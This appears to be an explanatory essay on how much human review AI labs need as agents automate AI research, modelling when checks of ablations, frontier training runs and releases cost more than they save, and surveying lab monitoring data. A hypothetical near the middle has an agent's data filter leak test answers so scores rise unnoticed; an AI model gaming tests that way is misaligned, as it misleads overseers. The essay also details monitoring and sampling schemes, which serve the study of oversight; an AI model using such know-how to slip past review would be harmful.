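# Human review of small experiments and of frontier training and release decisions in automated AI research

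## What does an AI lab decide, and what does each decision cost if it is wrong?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The work includes choosing research ideas, writing code to test them, training new models and deciding when to release them to the public. AI labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already give part of this work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. The labs intend to hand over more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

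Human review means any examination of an AI's work by a person who could change or stop it. How much review a decision needs depends largely on its stakes, meaning the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead, counting money, time, harm to outsiders and how hard it is to undo. Running the wrong small experiment wastes a day, while training the wrong flagship model ties up a very large computer for months. Humans may therefore stop reviewing small decisions long before they stop reviewing large ones, and people disagree about whether AI research would then count as fully automated.

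### One idea, from first test to release

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Hypotheses came fairly quickly, and coding and debugging took most of the time. The example below is based on one of the sample tasks in those interviews. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word in a text to the other words, and it takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Sparse attention computes only some of those links. Suppose someone at a lab thinks a new variant of sparse attention would make the next model cheaper to run without making it worse.

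The first test is an ablation, a small experiment that changes or removes one component of a model or training recipe to see what it contributes. Here it means taking a small model, replacing its attention, training it a little and comparing the scores. A single researcher, or an agent working on the researcher's behalf, can decide to run it. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing, so the cost has to be estimated. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour on one data-centre chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At that rate, running eight chips for a day would cost between about $290 and $580. This is an illustration, not any lab's figure, and some ablations are much bigger, but the cost is on the order of hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the work takes hours or days.

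If the small model does well, the lab can test whether the recipe holds as scale grows with an intermediate run, which is larger than an ablation and smaller than the training of a flagship model. A recipe that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, and the reverse can also happen. One of Owen's interviewees spoke of new training methods that had never worked on small models and now work. Again as an illustration, a thousand chips for two weeks would cost roughly $500,000 to $1 million at the same rental rates. Other teams cannot use those chips during the run, so the choice no longer belongs to one researcher, and someone has to weigh the idea against competing ones.

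The next step is the frontier training run, which produces the lab's next leading model and occupies a large computing cluster for weeks or months. The new attention mechanism is now one of many changes combined in a single recipe. The lab's leadership decides whether to start the run, under procedures that differ between companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. Both estimates are significantly uncertain because they rest on vague public statements by xAI. At that scale, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would run for a little over three months, at nearly $5 million a day.

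Grok 4 is an old model by now. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, which would raise Grok 4's $490 million to about $1.7 billion after one year. However, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that, as of July 2026, it still cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices. The database covers only some models and may be out of date. Half a billion to a few billion dollars seems a fair range for the cost of a frontier run at the end of 2026.

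Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach an economic ceiling of roughly nine months around 2027. The ceiling exists because methods and chips keep improving. A long run ties a lab to the methods it started with, so past a certain length the lab would do better to wait for better ones.

After a large training run starts, the lab still has many smaller decisions to make. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring such a run is tricky and depends on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. For example, if the model's measured error suddenly jumps, a person or an automated system must decide whether to wait for it to recover or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

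Internal deployment means using a finished model inside the lab, including for research, whether or not the lab ever releases it. Management decides who may use the model and what it may access. Running a thousand chips around the clock for staff would cost $36,000 to $72,000 a day at the rates that Denain and Wu assume, which is modest next to the cost of training. Granting the model access is the larger commitment, because it may now write the lab's code, launch experiments and help build its own successor, and a fault in the model can pass into all of these. Chan and colleagues list more frequent errors in the research process among the risks of automating research, along with, at worst, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

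The leadership also decides whether to release the model to people outside the lab. Release commits the company to a great deal of inference, the computing that runs finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that inference for all its products cost something like $8 billion in 2025. A lab would not lose all of that money on a mistaken release, because customers pay for much of the service and the company can shut it down. The serious losses come from harm done to people by the model or by those who use it.

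### Where the research budget goes

Despite these prices, the available estimates put frontier runs at a quarter or less of a lab's research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models took just under 10% of it. They estimate that final runs took 23% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

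The totals for the Chinese companies come from their own filings. The share for final runs is an estimate, which starts from the number of arithmetic operations that a model's training required:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and Denain and Wu put it at 15% to 35% for the main part of training. They assume the chip is Nvidia's H800, which performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour at 25% utilisation. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then need about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost a little over $2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Because both utilisation and price are uncertain, they draw both at random many thousands of times and report the spread of the results.

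Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, one of which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The rest of the money pays for ablations, but also for larger scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Still, final runs can use less computing while the rest of development uses more. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less computing in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but that its development as a whole probably used more.

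This matters for human review because decisions that are individually cheap can add up to most of the spending. If OpenAI divides its $50 billion for 2026 as it did its earlier budgets, with half for research and development and a tenth of that half for final runs, it will spend about $2.5 billion on final runs and more than $22 billion on the rest of research and development. This is a rough extrapolation from old ratios, but a lab could require a person to approve every frontier run while letting agents decide how to spend most of its research budget.

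### Why price is a poor guide to stakes

The stakes of a decision include money, time, reversibility, harm to outsiders, and how long an error stays hidden. Money and time are the easiest to count. The costs in the table below are orders of magnitude, and the other entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Decision | Money and time | Way back | Harm to outsiders | How long an error can hide |
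|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Hundreds or thousands of dollars; hours or days | Run it again | None directly | Until someone repeats the test, which may be never |
| Intermediate run | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars; days or weeks | Run it again, at a price | None directly | Often until the frontier run |
| Frontier training run | Half a billion to a few billion dollars; months | Stop early and lose what the run has cost so far | Little before anyone uses the model | Hours for a crash, months for a flaw in behaviour |
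| Internal deployment | Tens of thousands of dollars a day | Withdraw access, then check what the model wrote | Possible, through security failures or a flawed successor | Weeks or longer |
| Release | Mainly the cost of serving users | Close the service; no way back for published weights | Potentially the largest | From minutes to years |

A change that costs little to make can be expensive if it is wrong. Suppose an agent adjusts the filter that cleans the training data, and the new filter lets through web pages that contain the answers to a standard test. The change costs almost nothing, no program crashes, and the scores go up, so the team adopts the filter. The team may not notice the mistake until after the frontier run, when the model does worse in real use than they expected from its scores. By then, other experiments will have relied on the same data. One researcher Owen interviewed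 made a related point about ordinary bugs, saying that code is much harder to debug when it gives wrong results without throwing an error.

A lab can take even longer to notice that it has wrongly rejected a good idea. Another of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper, such as a new attention variant, and hearing back that it had failed. The method may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake. If the lab wrongly blames the method and drops it, it loses a good idea because of an experiment that took an afternoon of computing, and it may never have a reason to try the method again.

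A frontier run is nearly the opposite. It is the most expensive item in the table, but the lab pays for it day by day. If a run with Grok 4's estimated cost were spread evenly over a hundred days, a lab that stopped after ten would lose about a tenth of the money. Even a completed run that disappoints may hurt mainly the company that paid for it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. If he is right, the disappointment was costly and quickly visible, but did little harm to anyone outside the company.

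Two kinds of release may cost the same to prepare but differ in how far the lab can reverse them. When a lab keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it there, it can switch the service off. When it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy them and the lab cannot recall them. Switching off a service or closing a user's account prevents further copying of the model's outputs, but does not retrieve what the user has already copied. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train its own models.

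Chan and colleagues argue that if automation speeds up AI progress, a decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in abilities than it does today. That decision would then carry higher stakes, even if the model cost the same to develop.

### A list of the work and a scale for its automation

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) is the fullest public attempt to list what an AI lab does. It is modeled on a US database that economists use to study automation, which describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. The database's entries are far too broad for this purpose, so Epoch AI wrote more than sixty tasks of its own, in six groups that follow the research cycle. The website Envisioning lists the groups as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI also rated how far it thinks current AI systems automate each task.

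| Rating | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Does all the work |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polish | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs |
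| 5 | Does the task end to end | Has little or no involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It tried to split any task whose parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and it gave more detail where a task needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of a model's training. In the attention example, moving an idea from an ablation to an intermediate run takes the same kind of judgement.

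The groups sort tasks by kind of work, not by stakes. Run, for example, covers both executing training runs and deploying systems to the public. Its three subgroups are monitoring runs, keeping the computing clusters healthy, and keeping the live service reliable. A high average rating for such a group would therefore be weak evidence of who makes the expensive or irreversible decisions in it. Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of today's tasks would miss any progress that future AI systems might make by routes that look nothing like today's human research.

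Human approval is part of the description of a 4 but not of a 5. But a 4 could describe either an agent that waits for permission at every turn or one that works alone for a month and then asks for approval once, so the rating also needs a description of how the person reviews the work.

### Forms of human review

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By that definition, someone who approves a plan without understanding it has very little oversight. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. A lab with enough staff and good tools can still have a gap, since it may skip checks to save money or through negligence.

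The tightest form of control is to require a sign-off, a person's explicit approval, before every step. The agent proposes an edit to the attention code and waits, then proposes a test run and waits again. The work moves no faster than the person can read, and someone who approves two hundred steps a day will probably not be reading very closely by the end of the day.

Under supervision with power to interrupt, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. This suits a large training run, where some problems show up on a chart within hours and each hour of delay costs a known amount. It does little against actions that finish before anyone can react, such as publishing weights, or against errors that look like improvements on the chart, such as the leaky data filter.

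A lab that runs thousands of ablations might prefer to review only a sample of them. If agents complete 2,500 experiments and a person examines 50 at random, a mistake that occurs in one experiment in ten has about a half-percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of being missed. If only one of the 2,500 experiments contains the mistake, the sample has a 2% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore useful for finding frequent mistakes but likely to miss a single disastrous one. It also requires many similar decisions, and releases are too few and too different from one another to review this way.

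The last form is approval only at set points. Agents work freely between them, and a person signs off before, for example, any run above a certain size, the internal deployment of a new model, or its release. This takes little time because the points are few, and a lab can combine it with reviewing a sample of the ablations and live monitoring of the large runs. But the person who signs off sees a summary of thousands of steps and very few of the steps themselves. If the leaky filter was added months earlier, they will see excellent scores and probably not the filter that produced them.

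## When is a person's check worth its price?

Every human review takes someone's time, and most also delay the work. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how often the AI gets that kind of decision wrong and how much loss a reviewer can prevent when it does.

### The review threshold

Suppose an agent proposes an experiment and a person can examine the proposal before it runs. Let p be the AI's error rate, meaning the chance that the proposal is a mistake and should not go ahead. If it is a mistake, the reviewer catches it with probability d and saves the lab the loss L. The review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and whatever the lab loses while the work waits. A check therefore saves p × d × L on average, and it pays when

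p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the review threshold, the AI error rate above which a human check saves more than it costs:

review threshold = c ÷ (d × L)

As an AI improves, its error rate may fall so low that a person's check costs more than it saves. A lab that cared only about cost would then hand the decision to the AI.

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any lab. They assume that the reviewer catches half of all mistakes (d = 0.5) and that a wrong decision wastes the full price of the work.

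| Decision | Loss if wrong | Cost of review | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $200 | $75 | 75% |
| Small research project | $18,000 | $600 | 6.7% |
| Intermediate run | $2 million | $20,000 | 2% |
| Frontier training run | $500 million | $1 million | 0.4% |

At these prices, having a person approve every ablation would not be worthwhile even if the agent got two in three wrong. But a frontier run would be worth checking even if the agent got only one in a hundred wrong, because the check would cost $1 million and save $2.5 million on average.

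L is the whole loss from a mistake, not just the price of the work. Testing the leaky data filter might cost $200, but the leak might do $1 million of damage to later experiments. If a $75 review has only a 5% chance of spotting the leak, the threshold is 0.15%, lower than the one for the frontier run. A lab following the rule would therefore keep reviewing changes to its data filters after it had stopped reviewing frontier runs. If the lab stops a frontier run early and loses only a tenth of the $500 million, the threshold for that run rises to 4%.

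The lab may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose a mistaken release would cost the lab $500 million and outsiders another $4.5 billion, and that a $1 million review would catch the mistake half the time. A lab that counted only its own losses would drop the review once the error rate fell below 0.4%, although counting outsiders' losses too, the review would be worth its price until the rate fell below 0.04%.

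### The time between handovers

Suppose the AI's error rate halves every h months. If it starts at p₀, then after t months it is p₀ × 2^(−t/h), and it reaches a threshold T when t = h × log₂(p₀ ÷ T). For two decisions with thresholds T₁ and T₂, subtracting one date from the other gives

gap = h × log₂(T₁ ÷ T₂)

The time between when a lab stops reviewing one kind of work and when it stops reviewing another doesn't depend on the starting error rate, which nobody outside the labs knows. Going from the ablation's 75% to the frontier run's 0.4% takes about 7.6 halvings. If the error rate halves every six months, the lab would stop reviewing frontier runs 45 months after it stopped reviewing ablations. If it halves every three months, the gap is 23 months. At the six-month rate, the lab would stop reviewing small projects 21 months after ablations, intermediate runs about 10 months after that,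 and frontier runs another 14 months later.

The gap is only two to four years, even though the frontier run's stakes are 2.5 million times the ablation's, because review costs rise along with the stakes. If every review cost $75, it would take about 21 halvings to offset the difference in stakes, and with six-month halvings the gap would be more than ten years. But the frontier review in the table costs some 13,000 times as much as the ablation review, which removes nearly 14 of the 21 halvings. If a review always cost the same fraction of the stakes, and reviewers were equally good at all of them, every decision would have the same threshold and the lab would hand them all over at once.

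It makes sense for review to cost more at the frontier. One researcher can judge an ablation in half an hour, while a frontier recipe combines the results of hundreds of experiments and may take a senior team weeks to review. Delay can cost more than the team's salaries. A cluster like Grok 4's costs nearly $5 million a day, so five idle hours would use up the $1 million in the table. The $1 million therefore assumes that the cluster has other work during the review. If the review also left the cluster idle for a day, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to 2.4%, and with six-month halvings the handover would come more than a year sooner.

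Because the gap depends on a logarithm, errors in L have a fairly small effect on it. Being wrong about L by a factor of two moves the handover by only h months. A tenfold difference matters more. In the release example, outsiders bear most of the loss, and the tenfold difference between the lab's loss and society's puts their thresholds 3.3 halvings apart. With six-month halvings, dropping the review would save the lab money but leave society as a whole worse off for 20 months.

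### Harder decisions, mistaken vetoes and repeated errors

The formula for the gap assumes that the AI is as likely to be wrong about a frontier run as about an ablation, which is probably false. A frontier recipe combines changes that nobody has tried together at full scale, and the lab finds out only months later whether the choice was right. If the AI errs four times as often on frontier runs, the gap grows by two halvings, or a year when h is six months. But a lab prepares a frontier run much more carefully than an ablation, and the intermediate runs should have removed many of the mistakes by the time anyone proposes the frontier run.

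The AI may also improve more slowly on frontier decisions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If the error rate on frontier decisions halves every nine months instead of every three, cutting it from 75% to 0.4% takes 68 months instead of 23.

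Reviewers make mistakes too, and some of them consist of blocking a good decision. Let f be the chance that a reviewer blocks a good proposal and G the cost of doing so. The check now pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

and the threshold becomes

review threshold = (c + f × G) ÷ (d × L + f × G)

Suppose the reviewers of a frontier run block 5% of good proposals, and each mistaken block costs $50 million in lost time. The AI error rate below which review isn't worth its price then rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. If the AI's error rate halves every six months, this brings the handover forward by about 11 months. At an error rate of 0.4%, the reviewers would rightly block 0.2% of all proposals and wrongly block about 5%, so 25 of every 26 blocks would be mistaken. They would save the lab an average of $1 million per proposal, but their mistaken blocks would cost it $2.5 million. In this example,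 once the AI's error rate is below about 1%, the reviewers cost the lab more than they save, even if they work for free.

A lab can reduce this harm without removing the person. If a veto only triggers a second review, so that it costs $5 million instead of $50 million, the threshold falls back to 0.5%.

The reviewer's chance of catching a mistake, d, may also fall below one half. As models improve, the obvious mistakes will probably disappear first, leaving ones that are harder for a person to see. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the basic threshold doubles and the handover comes one halving sooner. But halving the cost of a review halves the threshold, so better AI tools that make reviews cheaper could keep people involved for longer.

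With small experiments, the main complication is that an AI may repeat the same mistake whenever a certain kind of task comes up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example. An agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

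Suppose a recurring fault will spoil one in ten of the next 2,500 ablations. At $200 per ablation, the fault will cost $50,000. Reviewing all 2,500 at $75 each would cost $187,500, far more than the fault. Reviewing a random 50 would cost $3,750. If the reviewer notices the fault in half of the affected ablations, this sample still has a 92% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and the lab can then fix it everywhere. If the lab draws the sample early enough to prevent most of the damage, sampling saves money on average whenever the chance that such a fault exists is above about 8%. A lab can therefore sensibly stop approving each ablation while the AI still makes many mistakes, and keep reviewing samples for years.

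### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

A check before a release often includes waiting for test results or for a few weeks of experience inside the lab. Economists have studied the value of such delays since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version, in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land. Once they develop it they cannot restore it, but if they preserve it they can decide again later, when they know more about the benefits of each choice. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see what happens to the price of its product. In both cases it can be right to wait even when going ahead has a positive expected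 value.

Publishing a model's weights is a decision of this kind. Suppose a lab believes that publishing has a 95% chance of being harmless and bringing $300 million in benefits, and a 5% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected value of publishing now is $285 million minus $100 million, or $185 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead.

Now suppose that waiting two months would reduce the benefits to $280 million but reveal for certain whether the model is harmful. The lab would then publish only a harmless model, so the expected value of waiting is 95% of $280 million, or $266 million, which is $81 million more than that of publishing at once. If the lab learned nothing in the two months, it would publish anyway and expect only $166 million, so it would do better to publish at once. Delay is worth something here only because of what the lab learns. Fisher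 makes the same point about postponing an investment.

Economists have disagreed about whether two measures of the value of waiting are equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's measure, the quasi-option value, is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. In the example it is $266 million minus $166 million, or $100 million. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the gain from being free to wait, compared with having to choose now or never, which is $81 million in the example. Fisher argued that the two measures were the same, but Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's measure into the value of new information, here $100 million, and the value of postponement without it, here minus $19 million.

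Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that a decision-maker should act now only if the expected value of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus a "simple option value", which is what the chance to act later is worth even without new information. In the example, publishing now has an expected value of $185 million and the two option values add up to $266 million, so the lab should wait. If the lab compared the $185 million with only the $100 million quasi-option value, it would publish too early.

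Real tests can miss a harmful model. If two months of testing would expose one with probability d, waiting saves an expected d × $100 million and costs $19 million in lost benefits, so it is worth doing when d is above 19%. This is the basic rule, p × d × L > c, with p at 5%, L at $2 billion and c at $19 million, the cost of the delay. A lab that has already counted what a review might find should not add an option value for the same findings. It should add one for information that will arrive without the review, such as another company's experience with a similar model.

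If the lab keeps the model on its own servers, it can learn from the release and switch the service off if it notices harm. Suppose it would do so after $100 million of damage instead of $2 billion. Releasing at once is then worth $280 million, more than the $266 million from waiting. The two-month delay that was worthwhile before publishing weights is therefore not worthwhile before opening a service. A frontier training run is more like the hosted service, because the lab can stop it early. If the doubts concern a problem that would show in the first ten days, starting the run with a planned stopping point may be better than postponing it. The lab would learn very little from those ten days about a flaw that appears only in the finished model.

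### Choosing a level of automation

Engineers have long faced similar choices in fields such as air traffic control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. For a frontier training run, agents might collect the ablation results and work out which changes helped, a person might choose the recipe, and software might launch the run.

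To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues would first look at how automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, then at how reliable the automation is and how much harm its wrong decisions and actions do. Reliability and the harm from errors correspond to p and L in the review threshold. An automated system can take over all four functions if it is reliable and its mistakes do little harm. If mistakes do a lot of harm, there is a case for having a person select the decision even if agents collect and analyze the evidence.

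The threshold is more definite than the model by Parasuraman and colleagues, which has no formula for when to hand a decision over. But the threshold treats d as fixed, and they stress that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. A reviewer who has approved 300 sound proposals in a row may pay less attention to the next one, and a researcher who no longer designs experiments may lose the skill to judge them. Automating decisions about small experiments could therefore make people worse at reviewing frontier training and release decisions.

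The model's ten-level scale also includes steps between full approval and no involvement. At one level, the machine acts only if a person approves, and at the next, the person has a limited time to veto. Suppose a lab replaces the $20,000 sign-off on an intermediate run with a time-limited veto that costs $5,000, and the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake drops from 50% to 20%. The sign-off is worth its price when the AI's error rate is above 2%, and the veto when it is above 1.25%, so between those rates only the veto is worth its price.

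### How fast do error rates fall?

The dates in the examples all depend on h, the time an AI takes to halve its error rate. Nobody has published a measurement of h for decisions about training runs. The closest thing is METR's series of "time horizons". METR gives AI agents software tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long an expert needs for it, not by how long the agent runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

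METR published its latest results in November, using a new task set that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from The Information.

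Doublings in task length can be converted into halvings of the odds of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Going from 50% to 80% success cuts the odds of error from 1:1 to 1:4, which is two halvings, and a fivefold change in task length is 2.3 doublings. Each halving of the odds of error on a task of fixed length therefore takes about 1.16 doublings of the horizon. That is 4.2 months at the latest pace, or about eight months at the doubling time of about seven months that the paper found for 2019 to 2025.

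For small error rates, the odds and the rate are nearly the same, so h would be a little over four months, and the 7.6 halvings between the ablation and the frontier run would take 32 months. For large error rates, the odds fall by a larger factor than the rate. Halving an error rate from 75% to 37.5% cuts the odds by a factor of five, which takes much longer than halving the odds. Using the odds for the whole fall from 75% to 0.4% gives 40 months.

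This conversion assumes a particular relationship between task length and success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's version of it as

log(success rate ÷ failure rate) = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here α is the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the formula predicted results better when every AI had the same β, which supports using one conversion for all of them. But tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long barely differed in difficulty for AIs, so the formula fits poorly in that range.

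The frontier threshold depends on this region. A 0.4% error rate means 99.6% success. If the formula held at that level, a model that completes week-long tasks half the time would reach 99.6% only on tasks of about four minutes. Since difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, the true figure could be several times longer or shorter. METR does not report even a 99% horizon because, it explains, this would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike.

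The pace of improvement looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The gap between handovers depends on the pace, not the starting level, so that kind of error would not change it. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

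Results from inside OpenAI partly agree with METR's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. The error rate fell from 77% to 54%, a pace that would halve it in 14 months. But the odds of error halved every 4.6 months, close to the 4.2 months from METR's figures. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the agreement could be luck.

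*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) uses the same OpenAI data to argue that METR's results overstate how well agents do real work. Extending METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, though, which would lower any agent's success rate. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of around three hours, so if Naam is right, their 80% horizon is about 15 times shorter than their 50% horizon, compared with five times shorter in METR's results. At that ratio, halving the odds of failure takes about two doublings of the horizon, or seven months, even if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

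Error rates also vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of those checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The p in the review threshold counts only mistakes that would go ahead, and a success rate does not separate these from failures that anyone would notice, such as a code crash that loses the lab an hour or two.

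The pace may not stay constant. A METR report on Anthropic, discussed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the first halving took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the gap between the ablation and the frontier run would shrink from 45 months to 33.

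METR's November results are least helpful for the kind of judgement a frontier run needs. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can extrapolate a halving time from an error rate that is still close to 100%. Even when models start to succeed at such work, a lab that launches a few frontier runs a year will not be able to tell from those runs alone whether the AI is wrong once in 250 times or once in 25.

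## Which parts of lab research already run without a person approving each step?

Agents at the largest labs already take most of their steps without human approval. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company published in September. Software checks each action before it runs, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. At five seconds per decision, human approval would have required about 8,700 people working full time.

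A second system reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for closer inspection. The highest-priority transcripts, about 50 of these, go to a human reviewer. People at Anthropic also check agents' work in other ways, such as by reading code before they use it.

It is less clear how staff choose which tasks to hand over to AI. A lab that followed the review threshold would first stop checking low-stakes decisions. In practice, staff may hand over tasks that are short or easy to check. Nearly all the evidence comes from the labs themselves.

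### What staff handed over first

The earliest detailed account is from August 2025 and is now mostly of historical interest. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and usage data from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some may have counted tasks as fully delegated that still needed a light check, so the share that nobody reviewed was possibly smaller.

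Stakes affected what staff delegated to Claude. One engineer gave it throwaway debugging and research code straight away but kept design problems and anything conceptually difficult. Ease of checking seems to have mattered at least as much, since staff liked to delegate work that was much easier to check than to produce. They often did very short tasks themselves, and one engineer said they probably wouldn't bother with Claude for a job of less than ten minutes. Staff also delegated some work because it bored them.

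People are more willing to give an agent work that is easy to check, because they can tell whether the result is good. But by the rule for the review threshold, an easy check is also worth keeping until the AI makes very few mistakes. A researcher might let an agent write every plotting script and still look at every plot. Most of the labs' figures measure who does the work and don't cover who checks it.

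Anthropic's staff kept high-level planning and design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation for themselves. Many said this boundary kept changing. Over the six months before the survey, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code usage, and the number of actions Claude typically took before it needed a person's input rose from about 10 to about 20.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs. An automated review costs so little that it can be worth running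 on every change even if it catches only a third of the mistakes.

Staff were also giving Claude work that is harder to check. Anthropic's hardest category of coding sessions covers problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A lack of corrections is weaker evidence of a right answer when the engineer isn't sure what one looks like.

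### A research project that agents ran themselves

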